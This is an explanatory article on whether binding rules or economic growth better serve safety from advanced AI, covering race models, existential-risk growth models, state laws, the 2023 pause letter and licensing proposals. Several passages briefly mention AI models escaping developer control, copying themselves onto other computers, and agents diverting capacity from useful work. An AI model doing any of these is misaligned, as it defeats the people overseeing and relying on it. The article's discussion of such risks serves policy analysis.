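# Regulating AGI or letting growth run: the debate over which better serves safety

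## What the dispute over AI rules and growth is about

The debate is about how governments should treat the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Some people want governments to put binding rules ahead of these companies' commercial plans, because the technology might cause an irreversible catastrophe. Others expect economic growth, competition and fast innovation to make the world safer than such rules would. A third group thinks a country can have both rules and growth. The argument dates from the early 2000s, and by 2026 it had reached legislatures in several countries.

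Much of the dispute concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at least as well as they do it. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. Both terms describe what a system can do and leave open how it does it. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio treats disputes about whether machines have "true" intelligence as a distraction, because the danger depends on what a system can achieve. The gravest danger under discussion is existential risk, the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its future.

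Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models of their time. This takes a great deal of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and found that this cost had grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Few companies can pay that much, and those that do need large revenues in return. Lawmakers often use compute to decide which companies a rule covers, because it is easier to count than ideas.

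### Why a company may move faster than society would choose

Suppose a company can earn an extra $1 billion in profit by releasing a new model three months early, but the early release carries a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $500 billion of damage. The company is worth $20 billion, so that is the most it can lose. Its expected loss is 1 percent of $20 billion, or $200 million, so the early release looks worthwhile to the company. Society's expected loss is 1 percent of $500 billion, or $5 billion, which outweighs the benefits unless the early release is worth at least $4 billion to people outside the company.

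Economists call this kind of gap an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and that the price doesn't reflect. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) gives a formula for this gap for computer breaches. If *p* is the chance of a breach, *L* the company's own loss and *e* the loss to outsiders as a multiple of *L*, then the company considers an expected loss of *pL*, while the expected loss to society is (1 + *e*)*pL*. In the example above, *L* is $20 billion and *e* is 24. In the model, a company may hold back for fear of its own losses, but it still tends to deploy more than would be best for everyone.

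Bengio compares AI companies with fossil fuel companies and the makers of thalidomide, a drug with terrible side effects. Those companies found it profitable to ignore harm to others. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point about decisions to release and scale up models, and adds that the possibility of a catastrophe does harm through fear and the public response to it, even if the catastrophe never comes. Bengio and colleagues write more cautiously that market conditions "may" leave companies with too little reason to invest in safety, especially where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

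The argument gives good reason to believe the direction of the effect but not its size, because nobody has a reliable figure for the 1 percent. Externalities can also be positive. A model that speeds up medical research also helps people who never pay for it, and defenders of fast growth think this benefit is very large.

A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Race dynamics are the pressure on rivals to cut safety work because the first to succeed gains most. This pressure may persist even when the possible accident would kill the company's owners along with everyone else. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of a race to AGI, the risk falls on every rival alike, so it cancels out of each one's decision about when to deploy, and a bigger catastrophe does not slow the race.

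*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models AI agents that can divert part of their capacity away from useful work. When the whole economy installs more AI, wages and the shared level of risk change, and the agents divert more. No single investor has reason to consider this effect, which makes society's gain from an extra unit of AI smaller than the gain its owner expects.

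### The ladder of possible rules

Governments' main options for regulating AI, from weakest to strongest, are disclosure, testing and audits, liability, licensing, limits on the pace of development, a pause and a ban.

Disclosure rules let a company make its own decisions but require it to tell others about them. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies such a rule to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion of damage, for instance by helping to make a weapon or by escaping its developer's control. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are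 in imminent danger. According to KPMG, the law took effect on January 1, 2026, and a similar New York law follows a year later.

Testing and audit rules require someone to check developers or their models. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that requires yearly outside audits of the largest developers, starting in 2028. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) calls the requirement relatively modest because the auditor checks whether a company follows its own published framework, not whether the framework is adequate or the model is dangerous. Testing the model itself is more demanding, and someone must decide what counts as passing. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) raises this problem about proposals to make companies evaluate their internal models before using them to build the next ones.

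Liability makes a company pay for harm after it has happened, which in principle removes the externality. In the example, though, a court could order the company to pay $500 billion when it has only $20 billion, and no court would exist after an extinction. Smaller cases are difficult too, because model developers, application builders and users share responsibility, and Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether existing liability law is adequate. The California, New York and Illinois laws do not give injured people a new right to sue. Only the state attorneys general can enforce them, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains.

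Under a licensing system, a company may not train or release a model without government approval. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues for requiring approval before release because acting afterward may come too late. Licensing also shifts the burden of proof, so that the company must show its model is safe instead of the public having to show it is dangerous. Critics answer that licensing can protect the companies that already hold a licence. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry they were meant to restrain.

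Pacing would slow gains in AI capability without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. One possible tool is a ceiling on the compute used in a single training run. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues (2026) propose such ceilings to hold off superintelligence altogether, a stricter goal than pacing. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners use them for. Scher and colleagues think the scheme would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but warn that better training methods could weaken it and concede that the political will does not yet exist.

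A pause stops some kind of work for a period or until certain conditions hold. An open letter asked for one in 2023. Some later proposals would pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces the next, stronger AI. Lorica, who is sceptical of new regulation, asks what such a pause would prohibit. A programmer might use a coding agent to improve part of the training process, or let the agent run experiments and pick the best result. Nobody can enforce a law that doesn't specify which of these counts as recursive self-improvement.

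A ban has no set end date. On October 22, 2025, scientists and public figures, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The full text would keep the prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, denied that this was a ban "in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. The difference between a ban and a very strict licence is small, and depends on whether anyone could ever meet the conditions.

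The American state laws are near the bottom of this scale. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that companies should write and publish safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state rules.

### Three positions

Bengio argues for putting rules first because nobody knows how to make an AGI behave as its developers intend or when AGI will arrive, and laws and treaties take years to put in place. Waiting for proof of danger could therefore mean waiting too long. He accepts that AI could bring immense benefits, but would rather find the cure for cancer a bit later than risk everything to get it sooner. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening bridge, at a 1 percent risk of killing the passenger and two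 family members. He says any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström grants that AI offers far more than five minutes, but points out that it also endangers billions of people whom the companies have not asked. He concludes that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy.

People who trust growth and competition more than rules think governments should hold back because AI is poorly understood. A legislature that does not understand a technology can easily write a bad law, and bad laws last. Richer societies can afford more protection, and new technology supplies some of it, such as vaccines and better ways to detect disease. The US government took a similar position in February 2026, when its delegation rejected global governance of AI at a summit in New Delhi, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact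 Summit* (2026). Common Dreams reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said there that AI could not lead to a better future under "bureaucracies and centralized control". Most people on this side still want some law. Lorica, for example, would apply existing laws to the uses of AI, sector by sector.

Others deny that a country has to choose between safety and growth. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends an approach of "trust but verify" and suggests that high safety standards can make an economy more competitive. In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a federal bill with audits and incident reports for the largest developers. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), he said it would keep regulation up to date "without undermining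 American innovation". AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The economic argument for this middle position is that accidents and misuse destroy trust, and people do not adopt what they distrust. The position is easiest to hold when rules are light, cost little and block nothing. It is harder to hold once a regulator can block a profitable model, because somebody then has to decide whether safety or growth matters more.

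### The hazard rate, and two claims about growth

A risk that looks small over a month can be large over several years. The hazard rate is the chance per month or year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate stays at 1 percent a month, the chance of getting through a year is 0.99 to the twelfth power, or about 0.89. The chance of catastrophe is therefore about 11 percent within one year and about 45 percent within five. If the rate never falls, catastrophe is eventually certain.

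People often confuse two claims about growth and risk. The first is that growth is worth some risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström cites, would accept up to a 2 percent chance of extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström objects that a company could apply the same 2 percent to each new model, and after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. How much risk growth is worth also depends on how much people value extra wealth once they are well off. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner for whom the value of extra wealth falls quickly as people get richer tolerates very little existential risk, however fast the economy would grow.

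The second claim is that growth lowers risk, so there may be no tradeoff between growth and safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give the main argument in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Suppose technology passes through stages, and the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent a month in the first stage and halves with each new stage. If each stage lasts a year, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is about 21 percent. If progress runs twice as fast and each stage lasts six months, the chance falls to about 11 percent, because the world spends less time in the riskier stages. If progress stops in the first stage, the monthly risk never falls and a catastrophe eventually happens. Wealth also lowers risk, because richer people will give up more consumption for safety. In a 2025 version of the paper, they conclude that the least risky growth rate is typically above zero and may be high.

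Trammell and Aschenbrenner also state two limits on their result. Speed helps only if the later stages are safer. The result also applies to technology as a whole. If one dangerous technology speeds up while protective tools and policies advance at their old pace, total risk can rise, and in one of their examples survival becomes impossible. The result therefore does not settle whether to slow AI in particular while safety research continues. It is also not an argument against rules as such, because the safety that wealth buys in their model can include bans on risky ways of producing things.

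## 2002 to 2022: the first arguments about delay, wealth and racing

### Wealth, resilience and harms with no second try

The claim that wealth makes people safer is older than the debate about AI. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made it in the 1970s and 1980s, during disputes over nuclear power, pollution and chemicals that might cause cancer. In *Richer is Safer*, Wildavsky (1980) observed that between 1870 and 1970 safety from accidents and disease rose with industrial wealth, except perhaps at the highest levels.

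Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means preventing harm, from resilience, which means being able to recover from it. He explained his preference for resilience in a letter about the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor. Wildavsky (1979) argued in *Trial Without Error* that the first models of a machine are rarely reliable and that later ones improve because people learn from mistakes. A rule against trying anything without a guarantee of safety would have stopped the steam engine. Preventing every conceivable harm also uses up resources that society would need when something unforeseen goes wrong. He advised guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous harms, and using several sources of energy so that no single failure would be disastrous.

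Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), turned these ideas into a general theory. One of its principles is the "rule of sacrifice", that a whole system stays stable because its parts take risks and sometimes fail. For example, a market survives when one firm fails, and other firms learn from the failure. According to Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people can predict a change well and know what to do about it.

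Reviewers accepted much of this but questioned how widely it applied. Katzman (1988), in a review of *Searching for Safety*, agreed that richer societies are safer on average, but pointed out that people in Utah lived much longer than people in wealthier Nevada. Extra wealth may add little safety in a country that is already rich. Short objected that many "new" hazards were old ones that scientists had just discovered. Governments had paid for some of the monitoring that improved public health, so anticipation deserved part of the credit that Wildavsky gave to trial and error. Short also thought it unfair to ask people to bear the harm from other people's experiments.

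Existential risk poses a more basic difficulty, because somebody has to survive a failure in order to learn from it. Wildavsky knew that his argument had this exception. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that when the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". But Wildavsky also held that anticipation works badly when people can't predict a danger or don't know how to prevent it, and both may be true of AGI. He recommended sampling the unknown in small doses. AI developers can do this by studying the failures of weaker systems, but the lessons will protect people only if stronger systems fail in similar ways.

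### How much delay a percentage point of risk is worth

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) asked what humanity loses when technology arrives late. He imagined that humanity eventually settles the group of galaxies around our own, which has roughly 10 trillion stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, humanity would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives for every second of delay. This looks like an argument for the fastest possible progress.

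Bostrom instead concluded that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety far ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades removes a tiny part of the future, while extinction removes all of it. If the future would last a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point is worth a delay of 1 percent of that time, or 10 million years. Bostrom's own figure is "over 10 million years".

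The answer changes if only people now alive count. If none of them will live to see space settled, extinction would shorten their lives by about 40 years on average. Reducing the risk by 1 percentage point would then add 0.4 years, or about five months, to each person's life expectancy. On this view, Bostrom considered extinction a very large disaster, but one comparable to poverty or disease.

People alive today may live until technology can extend their lives enormously, and Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance of this below about 1 percent. They would lose a great deal in a catastrophe, but also by dying of old age before the technology arrived, so they have to weigh one danger against the other. Bostrom took up this problem again in 2026. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about how bad a ten-year delay would be.

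Bostrom's larger figure also depends on the danger being temporary. If humanity faced a 0.1 percent risk of extinction every year forever, it could expect to last about 1,000 years, and 1 percent of that is only 10 years. Thorstad (2022) similarly argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. Even if Bostrom's figure is right, it gives the value of safety in years of delay and doesn't show whether a delay would make anyone safer.

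In a 2002 paper, Bostrom had already proposed an alternative to choosing between fast and slow progress, which was to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. He called this differential technological development. The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than their dates. For example, a vaccine can prevent a pandemic if it exists before someone engineers the virus, but if it arrives a year later it can only help end one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly think that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

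This proposal fits either side of the debate, because a government can carry it out with subsidies, restrictions or both. But the two kinds of technology are hard to tell apart. Wildavsky believed that safety and harm are "intertwined in the same acts and objects", and AI has many examples. Research on making a model follow instructions more reliably is safety research, but it also makes the model easier to sell, which gives its developer money to build a stronger one. Anyone who funds or forbids such research has to guess which effect will be larger.

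### A model of a race

Protective work also suffers from race dynamics, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put into a mathematical model.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

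A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. When the maximum *µ* is large, skill matters more and a team gains little by cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

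Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1, they know each other's capabilities, and enmity is 1. If both choose complete safety, their scores are 0.5 and 0.1, and the stronger team wins with no risk of disaster. But the weaker team could overtake it by cutting safety to 0.5, which would raise its score to 0.6. The stronger team then has to cut its own safety to stay ahead. The cuts end when the stronger team's safety falls to 0.4, which gives it a score of 1.1. The weaker team can match that score only by dropping all precautions, which would make disaster certain. The stronger team still wins, but with a 60 percent chance of disaster.

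Less enmity makes this race safer. If *e* is 0.5, the stronger team can keep its safety at 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. The weaker team could still win by cutting its safety below 0.4, but winning that way would be worth less than 0.4 to it. Letting the stronger team win is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so the weaker team has no reason to overtake.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. If a third team with a capability of 1.4 joins, the leader's advantage shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1. With enmity at 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90 percent.

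Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing about rivals can also raise the danger. Suppose no team knows any capability, including its own, so all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a small *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). With two teams, an enmity *e* of 1 and a *µ* of 2, this gives *s* = 1, or complete safety. Teams that know they are in a close race have more reason to cut safety than teams that don't know how they compare.

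The table below shows the chance of disaster for *µ* = 2, averaged over all possible capabilities, using the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

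Extra teams can reduce the danger, however, when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot. With *µ* = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is about 5 percent for two teams and 4 percent for five. Only teams with low capability take risks in that setting, and they are less likely to win against four others than against one. When enmity is low and skill matters little, knowing everyone's capabilities can also be safer than teams knowing only their own.

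In all these cases the most capable team wins, just as it would if every team maintained complete safety, so the race adds danger without changing the winner. A minimum safety level for all teams could therefore reduce the danger without changing which team leads. The rule would have to cover every serious competitor, though, because one exempt team could overtake the others.

Nobody can measure enmity or *µ* for real companies, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that precautions only slow a team down. Defenders of competition can reply that customers prefer reliable products, so safety work sometimes helps a company win. This reply is good for faults that customers notice before they buy, but weaker for a danger that appears only after the winning system is in use.

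Secrecy is not a simple remedy because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, it can keep teams from building the trust they need to reach agreements. They suggest merging teams, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims.

### Growth as a way through a dangerous period

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman treated haste as a danger. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, argued that faster growth could improve humanity's chances of survival. He wrote a first draft of *Existential Risk and Growth* in 2019 and published it as a working paper in 2020. Philip Trammell of the University of Oxford co-wrote the later versions.

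In the 2019 draft, Aschenbrenner gave the yearly hazard rate as

*δ* = *k* × *C*^*ε* ÷ *H*^*β*

where *C* is the world's total consumption, *H* is its total supply of safety goods, such as pollution controls and laboratory protection, and *k* is a constant. The exponents *ε* and *β* say how strongly consumption raises the risk and how strongly safety goods lower it. In his main simulation *ε* is 0.4 and *β* is 0.3. Doubling both consumption and safety then raises the hazard rate by about 7 percent, while doubling safety alone lowers it by about 19 percent. So if the world always spent the same share of its income on safety, growth would make it more and more dangerous.

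But richer people spend a larger share of their money on safety, because each extra purchase adds less to their lives and staying alive to enjoy their wealth becomes more valuable. Economists use a number called *γ* (gamma) to describe how fast the value of extra consumption falls. When *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and when it is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before. In Aschenbrenner's main case, humanity can survive in the long run only if *γ* is above 1, and he cites several studies that estimate it is.

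The hazard rate then rises before it falls. Aschenbrenner called this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that economists draw for pollution. Humanity may be near the dangerous middle, rich enough to build weapons that could destroy it but not rich enough to spend much on safety.

The chance of long-run survival depends on the total hazard over all future years, which is the area under the curve. If that area is *X*, the chance of survival is *e*^(−*X*), where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718. A total of 0.1 gives a 90 percent chance of survival, and a total of 1 gives 37 percent. Faster growth can make the curve steeper at first but still reduce the area, because the decline starts sooner.

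Aschenbrenner tested this by doubling population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year for 30 years, which speeds up the economy in his model. The chance of long-run survival rose from 19.3 to 20.8 percent. The hazard rate was higher for centuries before it fell, so people living at the time would have concluded that growth had made the world more dangerous. A temporary boom, with 40 years of fast population growth followed by 40 years of none, lowered the chance of survival by about 0.17 percentage points, because the world took extra risk without becoming permanently richer.

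Aschenbrenner also described a case in which no policy helps. If consumption raises risk much more strongly than safety goods lower it, and research progresses slowly, a catastrophe will eventually happen. He found this case "surprisingly possible" on the sparse evidence he had.

For the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner used a simpler hazard function:

*δ* = *k* × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*

Here *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that society allows itself. At first the best policy in the model is to give up nothing for safety (*x* = 1), and the hazard rate rises with technology. Once people are rich enough, *x* falls fast enough to lower the hazard rate. This was partly an answer to Thorstad, who had complained that writers asserted that there was a temporary dangerous period without defending the claim well.

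In one example, the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and the chance of long-run survival is about 65 percent. Jumping ahead by ten years of technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The 2019 simulation also started from 0.1 percent but gave a 19.3 percent chance, so these figures reflect the models more than humanity's real chances.

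In the 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that faster growth brings both more consumption and less risk until it reaches the least risky rate, above which more consumption means accepting more risk. Even someone who accepts the whole argument can therefore think that AI companies are moving too fast.

### Where AI may break the argument

The case for speed is clearest when the danger comes from technology that already exists. Nuclear weapons are dangerous as long as countries keep them ready, so it helps to reach a safer world sooner. But developing a new technology can itself be dangerous, as when a company trains an AI model whose behavior nobody can predict. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calls the first kind of danger "state hazard" and the second "step hazard", and assumes that advanced AI brings both.

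Doubling the speed of progress halves the total state hazard, because the world spends half as long at each level of technology. If the hazard rate is instead proportional to speed, the rate doubles but lasts half as long, so the total stays the same. If the rate rises with the square of speed, it quadruples for half as long, and the total doubles. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that speed has an ambiguous effect on danger that rises with speed. Good policy widens the range of cases in which speed helps, because people take more precautions when the danger rises.

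Slowing down is not automatically safer either. In Gan's model, slower development adds months of exposure to state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, so the extra time helps only if safety research improves protection during it.

AI may also advance faster than protective tools and institutions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective measures improve at a fixed pace, dividing the hazard rate by (1 + *t*)² after *t* years. If the dangerous technology multiplies the rate by the square root of (1 + *t*), the total hazard over all time is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If it instead multiplies the rate by (1 + *t*) to the power of 1.5, the total hazard grows without limit and the chance of survival is zero.

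If AGI came quickly, ordinary economic growth would probably not make people wealthy soon enough to help. But AGI itself might speed up growth. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) think AI that can replace most human labor could make the economy grow about ten times as fast, and they put the odds of this by 2100 at about even. People would then much sooner be rich enough to want more safety. But they would also have less time to pass laws and do safety research, and the wealth would come from the same systems that created the danger.

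The model's governments also respond well to what people want. Aschenbrenner admitted in 2019 that real ones probably don't, because protection from existential risk is a global public good that benefits every country, whoever pays for it. Rivalry makes this worse. In an online discussion of the draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objected that fear of being conquered can lead even rich countries to build dangerous technology. A wealthy country that strongly wants safety might still expect falling behind to make it less safe.

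### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

A developer can try to escape this trap by promising in advance to give up the race. OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, did so in the Charter it published in April 2018. It feared that the late stages of AGI development would become a race without enough time for safety precautions. If another "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping it. The Charter left the details for the two projects to work out, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

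In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, this promise would reduce both the number of teams and the enmity between them. With *µ* = 2, an enmity of 1 and full knowledge of capabilities, going from three teams to two lowers the chance of disaster from 53 to 42 percent. If one of the last two teams joined the other, the race would end.

The promise depended heavily on OpenAI's judgment. The company would decide whether a rival cared enough about safety and how close that rival was to AGI, even though rivals had good reason to keep their progress secret. A company that considers itself the most careful may never find a rival that qualifies. The Charter included no outside judge and no penalty, and people disputed whether OpenAI kept to it after the company had investors and a large business to protect.

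## 2023: the pause letter, licensing and the charge of regulatory capture

### A letter asking for six months

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its best model, that same month. OpenAI's Charter left it to the company to decide when to stop racing, whereas the letter asked all the labs to stop together.

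The pause had to be public and verifiable, and all the main developers had to take part. If they didn't agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. The companies would use the time to write shared safety rules with outside experts, who would audit them. Systems that followed the rules had to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That standard is far stricter than the law California passed in 2025. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of compute, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Other AI research and the sale of existing products could continue.

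OpenAI had recently written that it might "at some point" be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit the growth of compute. The letter quoted this and said, "That point is now."

Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were among the first to sign, and the list eventually reached 31,810 names. The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) that its staff had written the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and others, and that the other signatories saw it only when asked to sign. It also admitted that someone had maliciously added false names before it improved its checks. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune (2023) reported on the letter.

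No company paused. Gizmodo (2023) wrote that the supposed pause "was more like a firing gun". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate in May that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. But he described this as OpenAI's own schedule, and he thought the letter was wrong to set a fixed period instead of safety standards.

In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Tegmark told Semafor that he had never expected an immediate pause. He mainly wanted people to be able to discuss slowing down without fear of looking like "Luddite scaremongers", and by that measure he considered the letter a great success. The Senate held hearings, the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from companies, and Britain called an international summit for November. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited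 the letter with making it more normal to express deep fears about AI. It is hard to know how much of this would have happened without the letter, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were themselves alarming people.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, complained in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action" and pointed out that no new laws had passed. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the people behind the letter were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Other critics thought the letter exaggerated what language models could do and so helped advertise them.

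### One sentence about extinction

A second public statement followed on May 30, 2023. Its single sentence called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed it, and so did Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories.

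The statement attracted company leaders because it didn't commit them to any specific action. Signatories could favor a ban, licensing, more safety research or faster work by the most careful company. Their signatures made the danger harder to dismiss as a fringe concern, but didn't show that they agreed about policy. The statement also raised the awkward question of why the heads of these companies, if they believed their products might kill everyone, were asking the government to regulate them instead of stopping development.

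### Altman's proposal for a licence

Altman had answered part of that question two weeks earlier, on May 16, before a Senate subcommittee. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he proposed three measures:

1. A new agency would license any AI project above a certain level of capability, and could take the licence away.
2. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers.
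3. Independent experts would audit whether a model met the standards.

Senator Lindsey Graham compared this to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a licence, and Altman agreed that AI tools should need licences too. He wanted licensing for the systems that would come as companies approached AGI, and did not think the models of 2023 needed it.

When asked which systems the law should cover, Altman said a compute threshold would be the easiest rule to write, but he preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, such as help create new biological agents or manipulate people's beliefs. He wanted the pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, with lighter rules for smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects, which publish their models for others to use and change.

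The other witnesses disagreed with parts of this. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted existing agencies to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Marcus supported an agency that would review models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration reviews drugs, but warned that it could keep out "the little players" while changing nothing else. Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually come under the control of the companies they are supposed to watch. He proposed letting people harmed by AI sue its makers. Marcus replied that a lawsuit can take a decade or more.

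Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but that without money and scientists "you guys will run circles around 'em".

### How a licensing system might work

In July 2023 *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out a more detailed design. It was written mainly by researchers from research institutes, a university, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paper argued that ordinary product rules might fail because a model can have dangerous abilities that nobody notices during development, its developer can't reliably prevent misuse after release, and its abilities can spread to people who ignore the safeguards. For example, when Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, on public websites within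 a week.

The design has three parts: a process for writing safety standards, reports that let the government see what developers are building, and a way to enforce the standards. Enforcement could mean fines after a violation or a licence before release. Anderljung and colleagues also considered requiring a licence to train a model, because thieves could steal a model before its release and the company's own staff may already be using it. They compared this with experimental aircraft, which need special certification in the United States even for test flights.

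Developers and outside experts would test each model, and the result would determine what the developer could do with it. Anderljung and colleagues illustrated the levels with examples from biology:

| Result of the tests | Example of a model | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | Answers elementary-school biology questions | Release it without extra limits |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | Reads and summarizes research as well as a person, without new insights | Release it with close monitoring, perhaps for 12 months |
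| Some severe risks, some safe uses | Helps to design vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would evade them | Release it with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on users |
| Severe risks that nobody can reliably control | Designs a pandemic pathogen and orders its manufacture on its own | Keep it secure, don't release it, and consider deleting it |

Much depends on whether the tests can tell these levels apart. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that testing methods were at an early stage and that nobody could reliably predict before training whether a model would be dangerous. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the risk justified, and advised governments to begin with standards and reporting.

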